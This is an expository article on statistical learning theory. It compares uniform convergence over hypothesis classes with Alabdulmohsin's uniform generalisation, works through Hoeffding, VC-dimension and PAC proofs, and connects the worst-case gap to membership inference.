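# Uniform generalisation and uniform convergence: when a guarantee about the learner holds and a guarantee about its hypothesis class does not

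## How does counting hypotheses bound the gap between training and test error?

Statistical learning theory studies mathematically when a rule learned from examples keeps working on new ones. A spam filter, for instance, learns from a finite set of messages that people have already labelled as spam or not spam. We can compute its error rate on those messages, but the error rate that matters is the one on future messages, which we can't observe during training. Much of the theory consists of guarantees that these two error rates are close.

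Uniform convergence, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, means that training error is close to true error simultaneously for every rule the learner could have chosen, under one fixed way of scoring mistakes. Uniform generalisation, which Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin defined in 2015, concerns only the rule the learner does output, but it requires the training and true values to be close for every bounded score that could be computed from that rule. Textbooks usually derive guarantees from uniform convergence by counting the rules the learner could output and showing that a random sample is unlikely to be misleading about any of them.

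### Samples, losses and the gap

An example $z$ is one item of data, which in classification is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. A training sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ consists of $m$ examples drawn independently from the same unknown distribution $D$. A learner is a rule, possibly random, that maps the sample to a hypothesis $h$. The set $H$ of hypotheses the learner may output is its hypothesis class. In binary classification, a hypothesis assigns one of two labels to every input.

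A loss $\ell(h, z)$ scores a hypothesis on an example with a number between 0 and 1. The most common one for classification, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its averages are error rates. Two averages matter:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h, z_i), \qquad L_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(h, z)].$$

The empirical risk is another name for the training error. The true risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, which practitioners estimate by computing the error on test data not used in training. The gap is the difference between these two risks.

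The results below assume that the examples are independent and that the fresh example comes from the same distribution as the sample. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates a failure of the second assumption with a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. The model's accuracy can drop sharply, and no theorem of this kind rules that out.

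The gap is random because the sample is random. A guarantee in expectation bounds the average of the gap over all the samples the learner might have received. A guarantee in probability bounds the size of the gap by an accuracy $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the sample, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. The second kind is stronger. If the loss lies in $[0,1]$, it implies that the expected size of the gap is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. A guarantee in expectation alone implies little about the size of the gap, because a gap that is $+0.5$ on half of all samples and $-0.5$ on the other half has an expectation of zero.

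Even the stronger kind of guarantee is easy to overinterpret. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, points out that such guarantees describe what to expect before the sample is drawn. They establish that a procedure is reliable, but strictly speaking they do not assign a probability to the particular hypothesis it learns from a given sample.

### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

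Suppose somebody writes down a hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. Its losses on the $m$ training examples are then $m$ independent random numbers in $[0,1]$, each with mean $L_D(h)$, and the empirical risk is their average. Estimating the true risk is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from $m$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how often such an average strays from its mean:

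$$\Pr\big(|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

To prove the bound, let $\mu$ be the mean of each loss and take any $\lambda > 0$. The average of the $m$ losses exceeds $\mu$ by at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum_i (\ell_i - \mu)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda m \varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative random quantity reaches a level $t > 0$ with probability at most its mean divided by $t$) bounds the probability of that event by $e^{-\lambda m \varepsilon}$ times the mean of the exponential. Because the losses are independent, that mean is a product of $m$ factors $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(\ell_i - \mu)}]$. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ by Hoeffding's lemma, since the losses lie in $[0,1]$. The probability is therefore at most $e^{m(\lambda^2/8 - \lambda\varepsilon)}$. The exponent is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$,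 where it equals $-2m\varepsilon^2$. The same argument bounds deviations below the mean, which gives the factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.014, so an observed error of 10% puts the true error between roughly 8.6% and 11.4%, unless the sample is among the at most 5% for which the bound fails.

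The learner may instead pick the hypothesis after it has received the data. In Seldin's example, a learner predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. There are $2m$ students, and the learner receives the IDs and birthdays from $m$ random draws with replacement. Its hypothesis class contains every table that assigns odd or even to each ID. It outputs a table that matches the answers it has received and guesses the rest.

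The training error of that table is zero. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and on the others the table is right only half the time, so its expected true error is at least $1/4$. (It is nearer 0.30 when $m$ is large, because some students are drawn more than once.) A hypothesis fixed in advance with a true error of $1/4$ has only a $(3/4)^{100}$ chance, about 3 in 10 trillion, of zero training error on 100 examples, whereas the memorising learner has zero training error on every sample.

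Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a table assembled from the sample. Its proof needs each training loss to have mean $L_D(h)$, but the table's training losses are always zero and $L_D(h)$ is not. Seldin describes the same failure as a loss of exchangeability. For a fixed hypothesis, a training example and a fresh one are interchangeable, since either could have turned up in the sample. But under the memoriser, swapping a training example for a fresh one changes the output hypothesis.

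### A finite class

The remedy that gives uniform convergence its name is to ignore how the learner chooses, and to protect against every choice at once. Let $H$ be finite. For each $h$ in $H$ there is a set of unlucky samples on which the gap of $h$ is at least $\varepsilon$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that set to $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that a sample is unlucky for at least one hypothesis is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This step is the union bound:

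$$\Pr\big(\exists h \in H : |L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; \sum_{h \in H} 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2} \;=\; 2|H|\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ yields the basic result. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Because the inequality holds for all hypotheses simultaneously, it holds for whichever one the learner returns, by whatever method, including a method that hunts for the most flattering training error. It also vouches for a particular method. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a learner that outputs a hypothesis with the lowest training error in its class. Call the margin above $\varepsilon$, let $\hat h$ be the output of the ERM and $h^*$ the hypothesis in $H$ with the lowest true risk. Then

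$$L_D(\hat h) \le L_S(\hat h) + \varepsilon \le L_S(h^*) + \varepsilon \le L_D(h^*) + 2\varepsilon,$$

where the middle step uses only the fact that $\hat h$ minimises the training error. So the ERM does nearly as well as the best hypothesis available to it.

The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so it can stay small even when the class is large. Seldin notes that in practice finite classes mostly arise from validation. Suppose a team has trained 1,000 models and uses 10,000 held-out examples to pick one. With $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is $\sqrt{(6.91 + 3.69)/20{,}000}$, about 0.023, against 0.014 for a single model. A million candidates would raise it only to 0.030.

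The same formula applies to a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters, trained on 60,000 images. There are at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ such networks, so the class is finite and the theorem holds. But $\ln|H|$ is about 22.2 million, which gives a margin of 13.6. The bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It would take about 11 million examples to bring the margin down to 1, and more than a billion to reach 0.1. Networks with more parameters than training examples nevertheless often have low test error, even though the same networks can also fit randomly assigned labels.

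The vacuous bound is consistent with the memorising learner's expected gap of 0.3. That learner's class has $2^{2m}$ tables, so the margin exceeds $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83$ for every $m$.

The argument also requires the class to be fixed before the sample is drawn. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a toy problem. The task is to learn a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with values in the same range, from three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The functions $a_1 x + a_0$, with arithmetic modulo 19, form a class of 361 members, and one of them, $f(x) = x$, fits. The functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1 x + a_0$ form a class of the same size, and one of those fits too, although it sends 0 to 9. Counting alone would give both classes the same guarantee, but it doesn't apply to the second, because its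 leading terms come from a polynomial built to pass through the three observed points. If someone had proposed the second class before seeing the sample, the bound on its gap would have been the same as for the first. Counting cannot identify which small class contains a hypothesis with low error, since even a hypothesis with a training error of 50% can have a small gap.

A refinement relaxes the requirement that every hypothesis count equally. Before seeing the data, assign each $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow the sample to be unlucky for $h$ with probability $\pi(h)\delta$. The union bound goes through as before, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ satisfies

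$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Seldin calls this Occam's razor bound. It covers countably infinite classes and gives tighter margins to hypotheses that someone thought likely in advance. Seldin illustrates it with binary decision trees of any depth. There are $2^{2^d}$ trees of depth $d$, so he gives each of them the weight $1/(2^{d+1}\,2^{2^d})$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.04 for a tree of depth 5 and 0.19 for a tree of depth 10. The learner can search trees of every depth, and the margin depends on the depth of the tree it chooses.

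### Infinite classes: counting labellings

Most hypothesis classes used in theory are uncountable. For example, a line that separates two kinds of points in the plane has real-valued coefficients, and there is no useful way to spread a total weight of 1 over all such lines. Vapnik and Chervonenkis observed that most of these hypotheses are indistinguishable on a finite sample. Two lines that classify every training point the same way have the same training error, so they count as one hypothesis on that sample.

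The growth function $\Pi_H(m)$ is the largest number of distinct labellings that the class $H$ can give to $m$ points, over all placements of the points. For example, if $H$ consists of the lines through the origin of the plane, each with one side marked positive, then $\Pi_H(m) = 2m$. Each of these lines is determined by the perpendicular direction that points to its positive side. The lines that pass through a given point correspond to two opposite directions, so $m$ points in general position divide the circle of directions into $2m$ arcs, one for each labelling. Two such points admit all four labellings, but three admit only six of the eight possible ones. A class shatters a set of $m$ points if it can give them all $2^m$ labellings. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

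To show that the VC dimension is at least $d$, one shattered set of $d$ points is enough, but to show that it is at most $d$, one must prove that no set of $d+1$ points can be shattered. For example, linear separators through the origin in the plane have VC dimension 2, even though they cannot shatter two points on the same ray from the origin, which always get the same label. Linear separators in $\mathbb{R}^d$ that need not pass through the origin have VC dimension $d+1$.

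For such classes the dimension matches the number of parameters, but only by coincidence. Sterkenburg recalls the standard counterexample, the classifiers $\operatorname{sign}(\sin(\alpha x))$ for real $\alpha$. This class has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of the right frequency can give any number of suitably placed points any pattern of signs.

What makes the VC dimension useful is a combinatorial fact known as Sauer's lemma: if the VC dimension is $d$, then

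$$\Pi_H(m) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} \;\le\; m^d + 1.$$

The maximum number of labellings that a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce on $m$ points grows exponentially up to $m = d$ and at most polynomially after that. With $d = 3$ and 100 points, a class can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible labellings.

The proof is by induction on the number of points. Let $B(m, d)$ be the largest number of labellings of $m$ points that shatter no $d+1$ of them. Such labellings leave at most $B(m-1, d)$ different patterns on the first $m-1$ points. Some of these patterns arise twice, once with each label on the last point, so the total number of labellings is the number of patterns plus the number that arise twice. If the patterns that arise twice shattered $d$ points, then adding the last point would give $d+1$ shattered points, which is impossible, so there are at most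 $B(m-1, d-1)$ of them. Hence $B(m,d) \le B(m-1,d) + B(m-1,d-1)$. The binomial sum satisfies the same recursion with equality, by Pascal's rule, and the lemma follows.

We cannot simply replace $|H|$ with $\Pi_H(m)$ in the union bound. The list of labellings depends on the sample, so the hypotheses that represent them are no longer fixed in advance. Also, two hypotheses that agree on every training point can have quite different true risks, because the true risk depends on the whole distribution.

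The way round this is symmetrisation. Imagine a second sample $S'$ of $m$ examples, independent of the first. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, explain its usual name, the ghost sample, by the fact that nobody ever has to draw it. Suppose the first sample is unlucky, so that some hypothesis $h$ has $L_D(h) - L_S(h) \ge \varepsilon$. The choice of $h$ depends on $S$ alone, and $S'$ is independent of $S$, so Hoeffding's inequality does apply to the risk of $h$ on $S'$. With probability at least one half, $L_{S'}(h)$ is no more than $\varepsilon/2$ below $L_D(h)$, provided that $m$ is large enough for $e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2} \le 1/2$. In that case the two samples disagree about $h$ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. Therefore

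$$\Pr\big(\exists h: L_D(h) - L_S(h) \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\Pr\big(\exists h: L_{S'}(h) - L_S(h) \ge \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big).$$

The true risk has disappeared from the right-hand side, which involves the behaviour of $H$ on $2m$ points only. Now draw the $2m$ points together first and split them at random into two halves afterwards, which produces the same distribution. Once the points are on the table, the class has at most $\Pi_H(2m)$ ways of labelling them, and this list does not depend on the split. For any one labelling there is a fixed list of $2m$ losses. If the two halves differ by $\varepsilon/2$ on average, the first half is $\varepsilon/4$ away from the average of the whole list, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement bounds the probability of that by $e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$. The union bound over the list completes the argument. With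 probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$L_D(h) \;\le\; L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\ln\frac{2\,\Pi_H(2m)}{\delta}}.$$

Sauer's lemma bounds the growth function by $(2m)^d + 1$, so the guarantee can be stated in terms of the VC dimension $d$. For linear separators with 10 input features, $d = 11$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the gap between training and test error is 0.30 for 10,000 examples and 0.036 for a million. These bounds are not impressive, but they hold for an uncountable class and every distribution, and if $d$ is finite, they shrink to zero as $m$ grows.

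### Why infinite VC dimension rules out learning

For binary classification over all distributions, no cleverer argument would give guarantees for richer classes, even though adding up probabilities this way may seem crude.

Suppose $H$ has infinite VC dimension and fix a sample size $m$. Some set of $2m$ points is shattered. Let $D$ be uniform on those points, and choose each true label by tossing a fair coin. Because $H$ shatters the set, some hypothesis in $H$ has zero true error, whatever the coins show. For any learner, ERM or otherwise, the sample covers at most half of the points. The labels of the remaining points are independent of the sample, so the learner is wrong on each with probability $1/2$, and its expected error is at least $1/4$. The argument is the same as for the memorising student register, but with an arbitrary learner in place of the memoriser. Since the average over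 labellings is at least $1/4$, at least one labelling gives this learner an expected error of at least $1/4$. Because the error never exceeds 1, under that labelling it is at least $1/8$ with probability at least $1/8$.

Ebtekar and colleagues note that, of the functions from $n$ inputs to $k$ possible values, exactly $k^{n-m}$ remain consistent with the data after $m$ observations, and these divide equally among the $k$ values at any unobserved input. In the problem on the numbers 0 to 18, three observations leave $19^{16}$ candidate functions, of which $19^{15}$ give each possible answer at 0. A learner can beat chance only if something other than the data excludes most of these candidates. Restricting the learner to a hypothesis class of finite VC dimension is one way to exclude them.

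The definition that this argument refutes is learnability. A class $H$ is learnable if there is a learner which, for every accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, needs only some finite number of examples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best true risk in $H$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where this number must serve for every distribution. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984, and the usual name for it is probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. What Sterkenburg calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory is that, for binary classification with the 0–1 loss, four conditions on a class are equivalent:

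- the class has the uniform convergence property;
- the class is learnable;
- empirical risk minimisation learns it;
- its VC dimension is finite.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis linked uniform convergence to finite VC dimension in 1971. Anselm Blumer and colleagues connected that result to Valiant's definition of learnability in the late 1980s.

The theorem has a quantitative form as well. Up to constant factors, the number of examples that uniform convergence requires and the number that learning requires are both

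$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor of $\ln(2m)$ in the margin for linear separators comes from the simple proof, and sharper proofs remove it. So in the worst case over distributions, no learner improves on ERM by more than a constant factor.

That conclusion depends on requiring the guarantee to hold over all distributions. In the impossibility argument, the bad distribution depends on $m$ and on the learner, and real data may not come from such a distribution. Sterkenburg lists this among the reasonable reservations, noting that a worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic when some distributions can be ruled out, and that experiments as early as 1992 found much smaller samples were enough in practice. I take the theorem to settle what can be guaranteed from the class alone, but it leaves open how well a given learner does on a given kind of data.

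### What looseness remains

Even for a fixed class and in the worst case, the bound can be tightened when the training error is low. Suppose some hypothesis in a finite class makes no errors (the realisable case), and the learner outputs a hypothesis with zero training error. A hypothesis with true error above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The union bound then gives a margin of $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/m$, with no square root. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this margin is about 0.001, compared with 0.023 from the general formula.

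For classes of VC dimension $d$, the matching result for any learner that fits the sample perfectly is an error of order

$$\frac{d}{m}\ln\frac{m}{d} + \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The best known lower bound that applies to every learner is of order $d/m + \ln(1/\delta)/m$. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\ln(m/d)$, which is about 7 when there are a thousand examples per unit of dimension. Researchers took decades to work out which learners' error bounds need this factor.

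The logarithm comes partly from uniform convergence itself. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) shows that it cannot be removed for halfspaces (linear separators) that need not pass through the origin, in two or more dimensions. In the plane, the construction puts $k$ equally spaced points on a circle, all with the true label $+1$. A straight line can cut off any one of them. If $k$ is of order $m/\ln m$, the sample misses at least one point with at least constant probability, just as someone collecting random cards usually still lacks one long after drawing as many cards as there are kinds. The line that cuts off a missing point fits the sample perfectly and has true error $1/k$, which is of order $(\ln m)/m$. In a higher dimension $d$, the same construction works on $d/2$ circles at once.

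Kontorovich and Larsen prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every line through the origin in the plane that fits the sample has error at most $\ln(2/\delta)/m$, which is 0.0004 for 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$. As a line rotates away from the true one, the region where the two disagree is a double wedge that grows with the angle, so the wedges for one direction of rotation are nested. If a line with error above $\varepsilon$ fits the sample, then the smallest wedge of probability at least $\varepsilon$ in that line's direction of rotation contains no training point, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are two directions of rotation, so the probability that any such line fits the sample is at most $2(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Counting with the growth function gives a looser bound because it considers $2m$ labellings, and the union bound adds up their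 failure probabilities as if the failures were separate, when almost all of them overlap.

The other part of the answer is that learning does not need the logarithm, although some learners that fit the sample perfectly do incur it. Hans Ulrich Simon came close to the optimal rate in 2015, and Steve Hanneke reached it in 2016 with a learner that combines the outputs of many ERMs, each trained on a different part of the data. Both analyses still lean on uniform convergence for the individual ERMs. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, reach the same rate without it. In the realisable case their learner has true error at most

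$$9.64\left(\frac{d}{m} + \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the constant is smaller than the earlier ones by several orders of magnitude.

David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced a prediction method called the one-inclusion graph algorithm in the late 1980s. Suppose some hypothesis in a class of VC dimension $d$ fits a sample perfectly. If the algorithm predicts the label of each example in turn after training on all the others, it makes at most $d$ mistakes in total, however large the sample. A fresh example is statistically no different from a left-out one, so the expected error after training on $m$ examples is at most about $d/m$.

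That guarantee holds only in expectation, and the same algorithm can perform badly on a sizeable fraction of samples. To get a guarantee in probability, Aden-Ali and colleagues train it on the first $t$ examples for every $t$ from $m/4$ to $m-1$, and combine the resulting predictors. Starting at a fixed fraction of $m$ keeps the sum of the expected errors $d/t$ to a constant times $d$, whereas starting at $t = 1$ would make it about $d \ln m$.

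When no hypothesis in the class is perfect, the question of whether learners with optimal rates exist was nearly settled by May 2026. Kontorovich and Larsen report that they exist if the best true risk in the class is at most of order $d/m$ or at least of order $d\ln^9(m/d)/m$, which leaves the narrow range in between open.

The proof by Aden-Ali and colleagues relies on how one method behaves when an example is left out, and it never bounds the gap of a hypothesis that their learner does not output. It therefore carries over to problems such as classification with many labels, where uniform convergence gives provably worse rates.

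## What is uniform generalisation?

Like the analysis by Aden-Ali and colleagues, uniform generalisation starts from a single learner instead of a hypothesis class. Before defining it precisely, we need to specify which losses it covers, because they include scores that nobody considered during training.

### Parametric losses

Alabdulmohsin (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization*, calls a loss $\ell(h,z)$ with values in $[0,1]$ parametric if it depends on the training sample only through the learned hypothesis $h$. The 0–1 loss is parametric because we can compute it from the classifier and the example. The cost-weighted error rate used in fraud detection, where a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, is also parametric. A score that depends on whether $z$ was in the training sample is not parametric, unless $h$ determines whether it was.

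Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, study the same condition under the name distributional generalisation. Their examples of what it covers include the error on a minority subgroup, the error after random noise has corrupted the input, and the error after an attacker has altered the input to fool that particular model. A network can have quite different gaps for different losses. When Kulynych and colleagues trained networks on deliberately perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy under attack was about 30 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images.

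A parametric loss may use anything in the hypothesis $h$, so it matters what we count as part of $h$. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Learning and Information*, counts everything that the predictions rely on. If a programmer rescales the inputs by the smallest and largest values in the training data, those two values are part of $h$. If a procedure first selects input features, the list of selected features is also part of $h$. Settings that affect only the training run are not included.

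### The definition beside uniform convergence

For a learner, a distribution $D$ and a parametric loss $\ell$, the expected gap is

$$g_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{S,h}\big[L_D(h) - L_S(h)\big],$$

where the average runs over the draw of the sample and over any random choices the learner makes. Under the 2015 definition, a learner generalises uniformly if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a sample size $m_0$ such that $|g_\ell| \le \varepsilon$ for every $m > m_0$, every distribution $D$ and every parametric loss $\ell$. The threshold $m_0$ may depend on $\varepsilon$ but not on $D$ or $\ell$.

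In the 2020 paper, a learner generalises uniformly with rate $\varepsilon$ if $|g_\ell| \le \varepsilon$ for every parametric loss under the one unknown distribution that generates the data. The paper treats the worst case over distributions as a separate quantity, the learning capacity. *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (Alabdulmohsin, 2016) uses almost the same phrase, but for a rate that holds under all distributions.

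| | Uniform convergence | Uniform generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | a hypothesis class and one loss | a learner |
| What ranges over everything | the hypotheses in the class | the parametric losses |
| Distributions | all of them, in the usual version | all of them (2015), or one at a time (2020) |
| Kind of guarantee | in probability | in expectation |

The usual form of uniform convergence, which *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) also uses, is a bound in probability on the largest gap in the class. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, instead require the average of the largest gap to vanish as the sample grows, which for bounded losses comes to the same thing. Their form makes the comparison easy. For a given distribution, the two conditions bound

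$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\sup_{h \in H} |L_D(h) - L_S(h)|\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{\ell}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S,h}\big[L_D(h) - L_S(h)\big]\Big|.$$

In uniform convergence the supremum is inside the average, so an opponent who wants to embarrass us may look for a bad hypothesis after seeing the sample. In uniform generalisation it is outside. The opponent must write down a rule $\ell(h,z)$ before the sample arrives, and positive gaps on some samples can cancel negative gaps on others. But the rule may treat each hypothesis in its own way, so the opponent can prepare a separate trap for every output the learner might produce. (This freedom turns out to prevent large gaps from hiding behind cancellation, which is why the average guarantee also limits what can happen in a single training run.)

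### How much one training example and the hypothesis reveal about each other

To check a learner against every parametric loss, it is enough to compute one number. The number compares two probability distributions by their total variation distance,

$$\|P - Q\| = \max_B\,\big(P(B) - Q(B)\big) = \sum_{z:\,P(z) > Q(z)} \big(P(z) - Q(z)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all events. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Two coins that land heads with probability 0.50 and 0.54 are at distance 0.04. (These sums assume that there are countably many possible examples. Otherwise integrals replace them.)

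Now pick one example $\hat z$ uniformly at random from the training sample. If we ignore the hypothesis, $\hat z$ has distribution $D$, just like a fresh example. If we know which hypothesis the learner produced, $\hat z$ may have a different distribution, because the learner used it. Write $D_h(z)$ for the probability that $\hat z = z$ given that the learner output $h$. The variational information is

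$$J = \big\|P_{(h,\hat z)} - P_h \times D\big\| = \mathbb{E}_h\,\|D_h - D\|.$$

$J$ is the distance between the distribution of a hypothesis paired with an example used to train it and that of a hypothesis paired with a fresh example. If the hypothesis and the training example are independent, $J$ is 0.

By symmetry, $J$ is also the average total variation distance between the distribution of the learner's output and the same distribution once we know one training example. This is why the 2015 paper calls its condition algorithmic stability. It calls a learner stable if the overlap $1 - J$ tends to 1 for all distributions. $J$ can be small even for a learner that makes no random choices, since the other $m-1$ examples remain random when we fix one.

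### Why the worst gap equals J

Alabdulmohsin's central theorem is that, for every learner, distribution and sample size,

$$\max_{\ell}\,|g_\ell| = J,$$

where the maximum runs over all parametric losses. So $J$ is an exact value for the worst expected gap, whereas the margins from counting hypotheses are only upper bounds.

We first show that no parametric loss has a larger gap than $J$. The average loss over the sample is the expected loss on a random training example $\hat z$. Given $h$, that example has distribution $D_h$, and a fresh example has distribution $D$. Therefore

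$$g_\ell = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\sum_z \ell(h,z)\,\big(D(z) - D_h(z)\big)\Big].$$

This step needs the loss to be parametric. If the loss could depend on the sample directly, it could still vary with $\hat z$ after $h$ is fixed. For a fixed $h$, the positive terms in the sum come from examples with $D(z) > D_h(z)$. Since $\ell$ is at most 1, they add up to at most $\|D - D_h\|$, and for the same reason the negative terms add up to at least $-\|D - D_h\|$. Averaging over $h$ gives $|g_\ell| \le J$.

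For the converse we need a loss whose gap is as large as $J$, and the formula tells us how to build it. Keep every positive term in full and drop every negative one:

$$\ell^*(h,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(z) > D_h(z), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This loss marks the examples that are less likely to have been in the sample once we know the hypothesis. For each $h$ the sum is exactly $\|D - D_h\|$, so the expected gap is $J$. The loss is parametric, because we can work out $D_h$ from the hypothesis, the learner and the distribution, without the sample. The proof can use $D$ because it is fixed and doesn't depend on the sample, but nobody knows $D$ in practice, so the worst loss usually can't be computed.

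The worst loss $\ell^*$ is sometimes a familiar one. Suppose there are $2m$ students, and a learner memorises the birthdays of those in its sample and guesses the rest. A student whose entry in the finished table is wrong cannot have been in the sample, and all the students with correct entries are equally likely to have been the random training example. So $\ell^*$ is 1 on the wrong entries and 0 on the correct ones, which is the ordinary 0–1 loss, and $J$ equals the learner's expected true error, about 0.30 for large $m$. If the learner instead published its raw sample, $\ell^*$ would be 1 on every student missing from it, and $J$ would be the expected share of missing students, about 0.61. $J$ is smaller for the table because its correct guesses look the same as its memorised entries.

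The theorem covers every loss, but Kulynych and colleagues point out that its guarantee for the error on a subgroup weakens as the subgroup gets smaller. A group that makes up 1% of the population contributes at most 0.01 to the average loss, in training or afterwards. A learner with $J = 0.01$ may therefore be right about every member of that group in the sample and wrong about every member who is not in the sample.

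The learning capacity of a learner is the largest value of $J$ over all distributions,

$$C = \sup_D J,$$

and it depends on the sample size as well as on the learner. By the theorem, a learner generalises uniformly in the 2015 sense exactly when its learning capacity tends to 0 as $m$ grows. The learner that returns its whole sample shows why it matters which definition we use. If the data take only a thousand different values, the sample comes to resemble the distribution, and $J$ shrinks to 0 as $m$ grows. But for any given $m$, we can choose a uniform distribution over so many values that the sample covers almost none of them, and then $J$ is close to 1. The learning capacity is therefore 1 at every sample size. Under the 2020 definition this learner generalises uniformly with a small rate on some data, whereas under the 2015 definition it never generalises uniformly.

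### The worst loss is a membership test

Suppose we have a learned hypothesis and one example, and we want to know whether the example was in the training sample. Privacy researchers call an attempt to answer this a membership inference attack. If the hypothesis was learned from hospital records, a correct answer can reveal that a person was a patient.

Any rule that answers yes or no from $h$ and $z$ is a parametric loss with values 0 and 1, if we write 0 for "it was in the sample" and 1 for "it was not". The average training loss is then the share of training examples that the test misses, and the true risk is the share of fresh examples that it correctly rejects. So the expected gap is

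$$g_\ell = \Pr(\text{test accepts a training example}) - \Pr(\text{test accepts a fresh example}).$$

This difference is the usual measure of a test's advantage over guessing. The loss $\ell^*$ is the test with the largest advantage, which is $J$. It accepts an example if knowing the hypothesis makes that example at least as likely to have been in the sample as it was before the hypothesis was known.

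Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) found the same quantity while studying privacy, in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. In their setup, an example is either fresh, with some probability, or drawn at random from the training sample, and they look for the most accurate test of which it is. If the two cases are equally likely and both kinds of mistake count the same, the best accuracy is $(1 + J)/2$. With $J = 0.04$ the best test is right 52% of the time, and with $J = 1$ it is always right. If the cases are not equally likely or the mistakes are weighted differently, a variant of total variation replaces $J$.

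One of their examples with $J = 1$ is least squares regression with more input dimensions than training examples, on data whose labels contain continuous random noise. The fitted function passes exactly through every training point and almost surely misses a fresh point. Checking whether the prediction is exact therefore almost surely distinguishes a training point from a fresh one, however well or badly the function predicts.

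Aubinais and colleagues also explain why the test must be evaluated on a fresh draw of the sample. For any fixed dataset, the best test is always perfect, because it can contain a list of that dataset. So $J$ describes a learner on a distribution before the data arrive, and does not measure how much one trained model has leaked.

### Two learners worked through

Let the data be $m$ flips of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varphi$, and let the learner output the fraction of heads, $h$. Given $h$, a random training flip is heads with probability $h$, while a fresh flip is heads with probability $\varphi$. The total variation distance between those two coins is $|h - \varphi|$, so

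$$J = \mathbb{E}\,|h - \varphi|,$$

the average distance between the observed fraction and the true probability. For a fair coin and an even number of flips this is

$$J = \frac{1}{2^{m+1}}\binom{m}{m/2} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi m}}.$$

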